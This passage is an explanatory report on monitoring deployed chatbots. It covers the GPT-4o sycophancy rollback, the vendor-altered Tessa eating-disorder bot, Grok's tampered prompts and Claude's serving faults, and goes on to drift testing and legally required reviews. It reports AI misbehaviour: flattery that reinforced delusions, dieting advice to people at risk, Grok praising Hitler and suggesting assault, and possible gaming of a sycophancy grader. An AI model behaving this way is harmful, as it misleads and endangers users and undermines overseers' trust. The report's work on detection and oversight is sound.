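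An A/B test can still be useful if the company also measures what users are likely to misjudge. For example, the company can have a grader check a random sample of answers from each version for flattery, regardless of how users rated them. The shop could also check both chatbots for forbidden promises before it compares their ratings.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In its second account, OpenAI promised to:

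- treat problems with behaviour, including personality and deception, as grounds to block a release, even when A/B results look good;
- add sycophancy tests to the release process and improve its other offline evaluations and A/B tests;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- let some volunteers try certain versions in an "alpha" phase before release;
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

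OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, provides the clearest evidence of change. OpenAI tested its models on fixed messages that resembled real conversations and could provoke sycophancy. Lower scores are better, and GPT-4o scored 0.145, the standard GPT-5 model 0.052, and the version that reasons before answering 0.040. In early A/B tests, OpenAI also checked a random sample of the standard model's answers and found sycophancy 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

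These are relative figures, and the card doesn't give the starting rate of sycophancy. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. If the same grader produced the test results, part of the improvement could come from training the model to score well with that grader.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) provides some independent support from human graders. Researchers held 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, and two research assistants and GPT-5 graded each one. In the chat interface, ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o and reinforced delusions less. Results differed greatly between the chat interface and the API, so a company that runs its automated tests only through the API may misjudge what its users experience.

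OpenAI's later tests also cover harms related to sycophancy. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes long conversations between the model and simulated users about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, in which a grader judged every answer instead of only the last. OpenAI also collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners, which resembles the promised alpha phase but isn't the same as letting ordinary users volunteer. According to the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), staff also looked for these harms during live experiments and found no increase in undesirable answers. Such checks address part of the weakness of approval-based A/B tests.

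OpenAI was still correcting sycophancy in GPT-5.5 Instant. Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* reports that the company replaced the model's first version after four weeks, and that one of its research leads listed sycophancy among the areas improved. OpenAI published release notes for this update, as it had promised to do for small changes.

The promise to block releases is harder to verify, because a good score in a system card doesn't show that a bad one would have stopped the launch. Commercial pressure also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

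### Whether the quick rollback was enough

OpenAI can fairly say that it found the fault quickly, since it had changed the system prompt two days after completing the release and began the rollback the next day. It also published an unusually frank explanation. In his blog post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) compares this explanation to a good report on a technical outage, but he thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers.

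Two former OpenAI employees quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* also welcomed the explanation but criticised the process. Steven Adler emphasised OpenAI's admission that it had run no sycophancy evaluations for the release. Ryan Lowe argued that any use of thumbs-up data is risky because nobody understands every way it can go wrong.

The fault was also unusually easy to see. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that people were complaining because GPT-4o was bad at being a sycophant, and that a more skilful model would be harder to detect. Users laughed at and shared GPT-4o's praise for an absurd business, but they would have had less reason to share a reply that slightly overstated the strengths of a reasonable plan.

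The rollback did not remove all the sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI restored a version from late March because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and programming, but that this version was also too sycophantic. That March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had received puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. OpenAI adjusted the restored version's system prompt, but its GPT-5 system card says that such changes affect a model less than further training does.

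Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. The April update was in use for only a few days, so these cases don't show what it caused. They also don't show how many of the crises would have happened anyway. But they suggest that public complaints about flattery are a poor way to find the most serious harm, because a person who believes the chatbot is less likely to complain.

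### What might have caught the problem

Nobody has published a replay of this update, and the conversations that Williams and colleagues studied begin in August 2025, four months after it. We can therefore only infer whether another check would have worked.

A dedicated test would probably have revealed the change, provided it covered praise and emotional validation as well as false beliefs. If the old version had flattered users in 10% of suitable test conversations and the new one in 20%, about 200 conversations with each version would have been enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But the March version was already too sycophantic, so OpenAI would also have needed a fixed limit on sycophancy, not just a rule that the new version be no worse than the old.

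An open-ended audit of replayed conversations might have found the flattery even if nobody had told the auditing model to look for it. The public noticed quickly, which suggests the flattery was common enough to stand out. The auditing model could still have mistaken it for ordinary warmth, especially if its own training had rewarded similar answers. Showing the model the old and new answers side by side would have made the change easier to notice.

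The data that Williams and colleagues published for GPT-5.4 give some reason for caution about replays here. In one category, answers that encourage harmful dependence on the chatbot, the replays predicted a slight fall from the previous model's 12.6 per 100,000 to 10.6, but the real rate was 32.1. A similar forecast would have given OpenAI no reason to delay the GPT-4o update.

The testers' doubts were the only warning OpenAI is known to have had from its own checks before the release. It couldn't reasonably block every update that felt slightly off to someone, since people disagree about tone and many such doubts wouldn't reveal a problem, but it could have delayed this one to ask the testers for examples and turn those into a test. If the examples had shown excessive praise, as the employees' account suggests, OpenAI could have run both versions on a few hundred similar messages and counted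 how often each flattered the user.

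## Failures caused by changes after release: Tessa, Grok and Claude

OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update it released but drew the wrong conclusion from the results. Even a sound test can become worthless if someone later changes the system and nobody retests it. This happened with Tessa, an American charity's chatbot on eating disorders. Later changes also caused failures in Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, and in Claude, the chatbot of the AI company Anthropic. The companies behind Grok and Claude say the language model itself was not at fault.

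### A scripted chatbot that its vendor altered

Researchers at several American universities built Tessa to help prevent eating disorders in women at risk. It led users through an introduction and eight conversations on topics such as exercise and comparing oneself with others. The researchers wrote its replies in advance, and software from X2AI, a company later renamed Cass, delivered them.

*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports a randomised trial in which 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder were given either the chatbot or a place on a waiting list. After six months, the women given the chatbot worried slightly less about their weight and shape than those on the waiting list, and their odds of remaining free of an eating disorder were about twice as high.

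Scripted replies can also do harm, as researchers found by reading Tessa's conversations every month. In *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) report that seven reviewers read more than 150,000 messages in at most 60 hours over six months. One user wrote that she had felt best about her body when she was underweight and could see her bones. Tessa replied that it was awesome that she could recognise a moment of confidence. The team rewrote such replies and found only a few minor errors among the 26,305 user comments from 10 March 2020 onwards.

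In February 2022, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) put Tessa on its website, and Cass ran it free of charge. Later that year, Cass added a feature that wrote new answers with generative AI. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said in Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) that NEDA's contract covered this upgrade. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that Cass never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it. After the upgrade, the trial's results no longer applied to the chatbot on the website.

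Signs of trouble appeared as early as October 2022, when the head of another eating disorder charity sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa recommended "healthy" snacks over crisps. The wording soon disappeared, but its origin is still disputed. Rauws told Michigan Public that it came from the script, while Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the research team, denied that her team had written it. Rauws also said that Cass corrected an answer from the generative feature in early 2023 after NEDA complained, but Thompson said she did not know which incident he meant. A dated record of every change to the script and the software would have shown where the wording came from and which answer, if any, Cass had corrected.

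In late May 2023, news that NEDA was closing its telephone helpline drew many people to Tessa, including Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had suffered from an eating disorder. Tessa told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week, and that she should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a NEDA vice president called Maxwell's account a lie, then deleted the comment after seeing her screenshots. NEDA took Tessa offline on 30 May, less than 24 hours after receiving the screenshots.

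NEDA's first explanations were wrong or incomplete. It told Cheddar News that someone had hacked the chatbot. In TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, Thompson quoted Rauws as still trying to find out how a "closed system" could have produced such advice. Days later, Rauws told The Wall Street Journal (*How a Chatbot Went Rogue*, 2023) that Cass had added generative AI in 2022. The altered version had therefore been running for at least five months.

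Thompson told VentureBeat that Tessa had strayed from its intended message in 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages, or about 25 times. At that rate, a reviewer would need to read about 3,000 random messages for a 95% chance of finding an error. Chan's reviewers could have read that many in less than two hours. The rate before May was probably lower, because traffic had risen by 600% and many visitors were testing Tessa with questions about weight loss. A tester who knew about the upgrade could have asked such questions on the day Cass installed it.

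The tester would also have needed to know the audience. Maxwell pointed out that the advice might sound harmless to most people, and a general-purpose grader could easily have passed it. Thompson told The Wall Street Journal that Tessa would stay offline until NEDA and the original researchers had revalidated all its content.

### Instructions that changed Grok's public replies

Grok, developed by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users in public posts on X. On 14 May 2025, it repeatedly brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The new text was an instruction to give a specific answer on a political topic.

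xAI already had a review process for changes to the prompt, but admitted that someone had circumvented it. By the following evening, the company had reversed the change, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports. xAI promised technical and organisational checks so that employees could not alter the prompt without review. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts so that the public could comment on every change. It didn't say what happened to the people responsible, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February.

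Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and, as Jewish Insider reports, gave detailed suggestions for breaking into a user's house and assaulting him. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI traced this to a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update affected code that feeds into Grok and unintentionally restored a set of old instructions, which remained active for 16 hours, until xAI switched off Grok's replies.

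xAI says it noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July and then tested which instructions were responsible. It blamed three passages. One told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. If a user had written something hateful, these instructions encouraged Grok to continue in the same tone. xAI deleted the old code, restructured the system and, according to News From The States, added monitoring and checks before release.

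This explanation fits the posts, but outsiders can't repeat xAI's experiments. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported that Grok had also received new instructions shortly before, to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased.

The July incident also exposed a gap in the safeguards promised in May. Willison searched the prompts xAI had published and could not find the "tell it like it is" passage in any earlier version. xAI published the prompts by hand, so the public record could differ from the text Grok received. In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025), members of Congress asked which of the checks promised in May the company had put in place, and whether its tests before the May and July updates had shown any warning signs.

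### Three faults in the service behind Claude

Anthropic runs Claude on several kinds of computer chip, in its own service and through Amazon and Google. In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers were getting worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three separate faults in the systems that run the models.

| Fault | What changed | Effect | Correction |
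|---|---|---|---|
| Requests on the wrong servers, from 5 August | Some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long texts | Poorer answers | Fix from 4 September, complete on all platforms by 18 September |
| Corrupted output, from 25 August | A faulty setting on servers with one type of chip | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in program code | Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September |
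| Wrong choice of words, from late August | New code exposed an older fault in the software that translates programs for the chip | The most probable next word sometimes dropped out of consideration | Anthropic reversed the change on 4 September for one model and on 12 September for another |

The misrouting initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it distributed requests among its servers, which unintentionally sent more requests to the wrong ones. The share peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Their later messages often went to the same server, so some people had a much worse experience than average.

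Anthropic normally checks changes with standard tests of ability and safety, brief manual checks and a release to a small group first. None of these revealed the problem clearly. The company says Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so a wrong word early in an answer didn't necessarily lead to a wrong result. It also says it relied too much on tests with noisy results.

An average can easily hide a small fault. Suppose the model answers 80% of test questions correctly on the right servers and 60% on the wrong ones. The last column gives how many questions are needed before and after the change for an 80% chance of detecting the drop, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm.

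| Share of questions on the wrong servers | Overall score | Questions needed in each test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 79.84% | About 980,000 |
| 16% | 76.8% | About 2,600 |
| 100% | 60% | About 80 |

A company could therefore detect the fault with about 80 questions if it tested each kind of server separately, but would need almost a million if it looked only at the overall score. A test that bypassed the system that distributes requests would not reveal the misrouting, however many questions it used.

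Users' complaints were also hard to interpret. The faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, and many people noticed nothing. Anthropic's privacy rules limit its engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users haven't reported. The first complaints came in early August, but the company didn't start investigating until late in the month. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's routine change.

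Anthropic has since developed tests that better distinguish a working system from a faulty one, and has promised to run tests continuously on the live service. It also says that it never lowers quality because of demand. Press reports such as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) repeat the company's account, which outsiders cannot check because they have no access to the servers.

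### The parts of a system that can change

Reviewing only the model would have missed most of these causes. The returns chatbot has five parts that can change, some outside the shop's control.

| Part | Change in a real case | Possible change to the returns chatbot | What the shop should record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | OpenAI's sycophantic update of GPT-4o | The supplier replaces the model | The model's exact version and the date |
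| Instructions | xAI's changes to Grok's prompt | A colleague edits the prompt | The complete text that the model receives |
| Knowledge sources | Tessa's generated answers drew on sources outside the researchers' script | Someone rewrites the web page on faulty goods | Dated copies of the documents |
| Vendor's software | Cass's upgrade of Tessa | The supplier switches on a new feature | The supplier's notices and the settings |
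| Serving system | Anthropic's routing and chip faults | Some requests go to a different type of server | The time and, if known, the server for each answer |

The shop should save what the model receives, not just the prompt file, because software may add text to the prompt, as it did at xAI in July. It should also require suppliers to announce changes in advance, since Tessa's operator and its vendor disagreed about whether their contract allowed the upgrade.

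### How long a fault runs before the next review

Suppose the shop reviews its chatbot every 90 days and a fault starts at a random moment. The next review is equally likely to fall at any time in the following 90 days, so the fault will run for an average of 45 days before the review, unless someone corrects it first. With an interval of T days, the average is T / 2.

Short faults are likely to begin and end between two reviews. If a fault lasts d days and d is less than T, the chance that a review takes place while it is active is

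d / T

| Fault | Duration | Review every 90 days | Weekly check | Daily check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's old instructions, July 2025 | 16 hours | 0.7% | 10% | 67% |
| Claude's corrupted output in Sonnet 4 | About 8 days | 9% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude's misrouted requests, until the first fix | About 30 days | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Tessa's generative feature | At least 5 months | 100% | 100% | 100% |

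These are the chances that a check happens at the right time, and the check must still detect the fault. At least one 90-day review would have fallen within the period when Tessa was altered, but it would have helped only if the reviewers had looked at the new answers instead of assuming that the script was unchanged.

A review can also examine stored messages from the whole period, which can reveal faults that have already ended. But if traffic is steady, a random sample of 1,000 messages from 90 days contains only about seven from any given 16 hours. If 5% of the messages in those hours were offensive, the sample would have about a 30% chance of including even one of them. Reviewers looking for short faults should draw some messages from every day and look more closely at the hours after each recorded change, although they would still find a fault only after it had done harm.

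### Checks that work between scheduled reviews

Testing after each change can find a fault before any user sees it. The shop runs a few hundred standard conversations and releases the new version only if it passes. This would probably have caught Grok's July fault if the tests had included hateful posts and used the complete instructions. It wouldn't have helped in May if the person who bypassed the review could have bypassed the test too. The live system should therefore load only instructions with a recorded approval, and an alarm should go off if the text the model receives differs from the approved version.

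But Anthropic considered its 29 August change routine, and NEDA says it didn't know anything had changed. A company can therefore run a short test after every change, however small, and keep the full test for changes to the model, the instructions or the sources. It should also run the short test when nobody has reported a change.

In a staged rollout, only a small share of users receives the new version at first. If xAI had applied its July update to 1% of Grok's replies overnight, it could have avoided most of the offensive posts. But someone still has to notice the problem in the small group, and Anthropic did not, although it used staged releases. One of its faults also grew long after release, when a later change sent more requests to the affected servers, so a first day without problems doesn't prove that a change will be safe when combined with later ones.

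Continuous sampling doesn't depend on anyone announcing a change. If a grader checks k random messages an hour and a share p of messages is faulty, the average wait until the sample contains the first faulty one is

1 / (k × p) hours

If a company checks 100 messages an hour and 5% of them are failures, it will take 12 minutes on average to find one. At Tessa's reported rate of 0.1%, it would take 10 hours, and a small charity that checked only 20 messages a day would wait about 50 days. Where privacy rules prevent staff from reading conversations, the company can send its own test questions through the live service, as Anthropic plans to do.

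User reports cost little and can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. Maxwell exposed Tessa's advice with one conversation, and complaints led Anthropic to investigate. But users have already received bad answers by the time they report them, and organisations often misjudge the first reports. At NEDA, a vice president disputed a true complaint, and months earlier someone had removed the sentence about snacks without establishing where it came from. Because correcting the reported sentence leaves the cause in place, staff should also check which version produced the message and what had recently changed, and try similar questions.

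For the returns chatbot, the shop could run a short test after every change and once a day, release new versions to a small share of customers first, and have a grader check some messages every hour. The 90-day review could then focus on slow changes in customers' questions, patterns in complaints, and whether the faster tests were still working.

### Repeated tests of hosted models

Companies that use a model over the internet often can't tell when its supplier changes it. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) drew wide attention to this problem. It reported large changes on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

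Critics objected that the study mistook changed behaviour for lost ability. If a new version writes the same correct program as the old one but puts formatting marks around it, a grader that tries to run the whole answer will record a failure, although the model can program as well as before. Similarly, if a test includes only prime numbers, a model that always answers "prime" will score 100% and one that always answers "not prime" will score zero, but the test doesn't measure whether either can tell primes from other numbers.

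The objection limits what such a study can show about a model's intelligence, but it is less reassuring for a company that depends on the old behaviour. If the shop's software is built to read an order number alone and the new version adds a friendly sentence, returns may fail even though the model is no less capable. The shop should record both whether an answer is correct and whether its other software can use it, because a wrong answer and an unusable one need different repairs.

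Another early project, *ChatLog* (2023), repeated questions from 21 collections of language tasks monthly and daily. Frequent tests can show roughly when a change happened, whereas comparing March with June shows only that something changed in between.

The problem still exists with newer models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A supplier can update a model without changing its name, so an unchanged name doesn't prove that the system is the same. Where a supplier offers a fixed version, the shop should use it, although this wouldn't have protected it from faults like Anthropic's.

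The same paper criticises earlier studies of drift for not stating how small a change they could detect. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that even an unaltered version gave different answers when asked again, in 2.8% of cases in one comparison and 7.0% in another. Suppose the shop asks its chatbot the same 500 questions twice in one day and 35 answers (7%) differ in substance. If it asks them again a month later and 38 answers differ from the first set, it has no evidence of drift, but if 80 differ, something has probably changed.

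This comparison only works if the shop asks exactly the same questions and uses the same order records each time. It can add new questions, for instance about furniture, but should report their results separately until it has run them at least twice. Otherwise, adding harder questions would make it look as if the chatbot had got worse.

The grader must stay the same too, which is difficult if it is also a hosted model. The shop can check for changes by saving the chatbot's old answers and having the grader judge them again in each round of testing. If 20 of 500 old answers failed in March and 40 of the same 500 fail in June, the grader has changed, and the shop can't attribute a similar rise in the new results to the chatbot. It should then have people judge the answers on which the grader changed its verdict, and regrade the old and new answers with the same version of the grader.

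Finally, the shop needs to record the model, instructions, documents, software and settings that produced each result. If the failure rate rises, it can use this record to restore the old parts one at a time and repeat the test. It may also have to restore several together, because changes can interact, as they may have done in the GPT-4o update.

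## Periodic algorithm reviews required by law

The returns shop can decide how often to review its chatbot, but public rules set when some other organisations must review their systems. The European Union, China, the US federal government and New York City have such rules. Officials wrote most of them for other software, such as recommendation feeds and hiring tools, but several also apply to AI systems that write messages.

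### The yearly risk assessment in the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online platforms. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has officially designated as very large. X, where Grok answers users in public, is large enough, but the returns shop is far too small.

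Article 34 of the text that the Council of the European Union and the European Parliament adopted in 2022 requires these companies to assess their "systemic risks" at least once a year. The article names four kinds:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression and the rights of children;
- harm to public debate, elections and public security;
- gender-based violence, and harm to public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

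The assessment must cover the design of the service, its "related systems, including algorithmic systems", and the ways people use it. The platform must consider how severe and probable each risk is, whether anyone could manipulate the service, and whether the risks differ between regions or languages. It must keep the supporting documents for at least three years.

Article 34 also requires a platform to assess these risks before it launches any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on them. The article doesn't define "critical impact", so the platform makes the initial decision about whether a feature qualifies. If its managers consider a new chatbot a minor addition, they may launch it without an assessment, and the regulator may learn of the mistake only after people have been harmed.

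Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks, which may include testing and adapting algorithms. Neither article specifies how many messages to test or what failure rate is acceptable. One platform could therefore test a chatbot on 100 messages and another on 100,000, and both could claim to have met the same duty.

### An audit from scope to response

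Under Article 37, each of these platforms must also pay for an independent audit at least once a year. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules for auditors.

The audit covers much more than algorithms. The auditor checks whether the platform complies with all the duties in the DSA's third chapter, including those on complaint procedures, advertising and risk assessment, and with any codes of conduct the platform has joined. X (2025) published an 86-page audit report covering 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025.

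The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer the auditor's questions. It also supplies the benchmarks it uses to measure its own compliance. The auditor then tests compliance with each duty separately. An appendix to X's report describes the nature, timing and results of the tests. To check the duty to assess new features, for example, an auditor could ask for a list of the year's launches, pick some and look for an assessment dated before each one.

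For each duty, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions. The conclusion is "positive" if the auditor has reasonable assurance, meaning high but not absolute confidence, that the platform complied. It is "positive with comments" if the platform complied but the auditor has remarks on the benchmarks or suggests improvements. Otherwise it is "negative". A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. In the audit report on its Play store, Google (2025) distinguishes partial compliance from non-compliance, but partial compliance still counts as negative, even if Google corrected the problem during the audit period. An auditor who can't judge a duty has to explain why.

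The platform must adopt a written response within a month of receiving the auditor's recommendations. It can reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes any alternative measures. X's auditor adopted its report on 1 September 2025, and the response from X (2025) is dated the same month. Platforms must publish the audit and the response within three months of receiving the audit, but they may remove confidential information.

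On this timetable, an audit may report a fault more than a year after it occurs. X's audit period ended a week before the update that led Grok to praise Hitler. If the next audit kept to the same dates, the auditor would report on the week of the update in September 2026, fourteen months later.

### Results of the first two rounds

In the first round, published in 2024, all of the 19 audited services except Wikipedia received a negative opinion, according to Compact's *From regulation to reality*. The second round, in late 2025, covered 23 services, but Temu and XNXX had not published their reports. For the other 21, Compact (2026) counts 19 negative opinions, a positive one for the pornography site Stripchat and a positive one with comments for Snapchat.

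These results look far worse than the figures from the auditing firm KPMG (2026), which reports mostly positive results. KPMG's percentages must refer to conclusions on individual duties, since only one service received a positive overall opinion in each round.

| Conclusion | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

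Both sets of figures can be true. Suppose an auditor judges a platform on 40 duties, each with a 6% chance of a negative conclusion. If the duties are independent, the platform has about an 8% chance (0.94^40) of avoiding any negative conclusion. With the first round's rate of 11% per duty, that chance falls to about 1%. Failures probably cluster on some platforms, but the overall opinion is still a poor guide. A platform with one small lapse gets the same result as a platform with twenty serious ones, so readers need the conclusions on the individual duties.

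The fall from 11% to 6% is some evidence that the audits led platforms to correct problems. But four services were new in the second round, and the percentages don't distinguish better protection of users from better documentation.

### Independence and depth of the audits

The DSA has several rules to keep auditors independent. An audit firm can't have sold the platform other services related to what it is auditing in the 12 months before the audit, and it must promise not to do so in the 12 months after. Its fee can't depend on the result, and it can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

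The platform still chooses and pays its auditor, who may hope to keep the client for the full ten years the law allows. Audits of company accounts involve the same conflict of interest, but they use long-established standards, whereas a company audited under the DSA helps set the benchmarks it is judged against. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticises the first round of audits but counts the publication of these benchmarks among their useful disclosures.

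Readers should look at the benchmarks because a platform could, for example, define compliance with the launch rule as having a committee that discusses every new feature. The auditor could then confirm that the committee met each month without finding out whether it had recognised a dangerous feature. A good auditor would criticise such a benchmark, but the DSA doesn't guarantee that every auditor will.

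KPMG also notes that open Commission investigations limited the auditors' overall conclusions. An auditor has good reason not to declare a platform compliant on a matter the regulator is still examining, so readers may learn least about the most disputed parts of a service.

A board of national regulators must publish a yearly report on the most important systemic risks and the best ways to reduce them. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) examines the first report's contribution on social media and finds gaps in its treatment of both the risks and the remedies.

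### The investigation into Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok to alter photos of real people, and some used it to make images of children undressed or in sexual positions. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) reports that the Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January 2026. The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform. It is also examining whether X produced a separate risk assessment before launching functions with a critical impact, and whether X sent that assessment to the Commission.

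In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) writes that none of X's three yearly reports mentioned Grok as a possible risk. One report called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread on X as a "low risk item". According to Vergnolle, Grok generated at least 23,000 such images.

The case depends partly on whether Grok belongs to the service that X had to assess or is a separate product with its own risks. Vergnolle studied the legal and technical links between Grok and X and concludes that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it. The wording of Article 34 supports her, since it covers related systems as well as the platform itself. However, her full study has yet to appear, and the Commission hadn't decided the case by early December 2026.

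The other main issue is what X should have foreseen. Article 34 concerns whether a critical impact was likely before the launch, which is harder to judge than after thousands of illegal images have spread. Sexual misuse was a fairly obvious risk for a tool that edits photos of strangers on request and can post the results publicly. It would be harder to show that a small change to Grok's written replies needed an assessment.

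A yearly review doesn't help if the platform leaves a system out of it. An auditor can catch such omissions by comparing the systems in the risk assessment with the features that users can see. This comparison would have shown that X's report left out Grok, which was visible in the app.

### How the EU has enforced these duties

The Commission has strong powers on paper. It can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide yearly turnover for breaking the law and up to 1% for giving misleading information. It can inspect premises, demand explanations of algorithms and, if users face serious harm, order temporary measures before it reaches a final decision.

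By early December 2026, the Commission had reached preliminary findings of a breach in 20 cases and fined three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. It fined AliExpress €550 million, Temu €200 million and X €120 million. It had also just closed a case against Facebook and Instagram after their owner, Meta, promised improvements such as easier reporting of illegal content. Critics consider the Commission too hesitant. It replies that its decisions have to stand up in court and that it wants better services, not fines for their own sake.

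X's fine was the first under the DSA and followed a two-year investigation. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that regulators objected to X's blue checkmarks as deceptive. X has asked an EU court to annul the fine, and the US government applied to support X. The fine did not concern Grok, but the case gives an idea of how long a final ruling on Grok could take.

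### Regular checks and filings in China

China's rules on algorithmic recommendation took effect in March 2022. They cover software that generates content as well as software that ranks or recommends it. Article 8 requires providers to check their algorithms' mechanisms, models, data and results regularly. It also forbids models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. The article doesn't set an interval for the checks or require an outside reviewer.

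Article 24 also requires providers to file information about services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Within ten working days of starting the service, the provider must give the authorities details such as the type of algorithm, its use and a self-assessment report. It must report any change to this information within ten working days of the change. Filing therefore depends partly on events such as a launch or a change, but a provider can file after users have received the first messages. Such services also need a security assessment under separate rules.

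China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They are aimed at systems that imitate a person's character and form an emotional connection with users, such as companion chatbots, so they probably matter little to a shop's returns chatbot. In the draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published in December 2025, providers had to carry out a security assessment and submit a report when they:

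- launched a human-like service or added such functions;
- changed the service substantially by using new technology;
- reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users;
- might affect national security or the public interest.

The final rules may differ from the draft in their thresholds and other details. The user thresholds are useful because even rare failures add up as a chatbot gains users, and the DSA's launch rule has no such thresholds. Under the draft, providers would also assess how well they recognise users in danger and how a person would take over the conversation. A test of answers to single messages would miss much of this.

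It is harder to know how well companies carry out these duties. The regulator's published lists show that many companies have filed their algorithms, but the self-assessment reports are not public, so outsiders can't tell how many messages a company tested or what it found. In November 2024, Chinese authorities began a campaign against harmful algorithms that required platforms to examine themselves first. The campaign shows that officials pay attention to the subject, but not that the regular checks find faults. Under the 2022 rules, the fine for breaking Article 8 is at most 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000), although the authorities can also suspend a provider's updates.

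### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how US agencies carry out the president's policies, sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI. Its memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 replaced a version from 2024. The strictest requirements apply to high-impact AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. A chatbot that gives an office's opening hours wouldn't qualify, but one whose answers largely decide whether someone receives a benefit could.

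Before using such a system, an agency must test it under conditions that reflect the results it expects in real use, and plan how to reduce the risks. If the supplier doesn't share its code, model or data, the agency must find another way to test, for example by sending the system questions and checking the answers. The agency must also write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data quality, possible effects and the plan for reassessing it.

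After release, the agency must monitor the system and have people review it periodically. The reviewers look for harmful effects and for changes in the system, its data or the setting where people use it. The 2024 memorandum required a review at least once a year and after significant changes. M-25-21 leaves the interval to the agency.

Agencies had a year to adopt these practices, and they must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, for instance if it would seriously obstruct the agency's work. The agency publishes an inventory of its AI systems and summaries of its waivers, but it doesn't routinely publish test results. There are no fines, and the agency that wants to use the system largely judges its own compliance.

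### New York City's yearly audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 provides some of the best evidence of how organisations respond when a law requires a yearly audit. It covers software that scores or selects job applicants and candidates for promotion. These tools don't write messages, so the results can't be used to judge the quality of chatbots.

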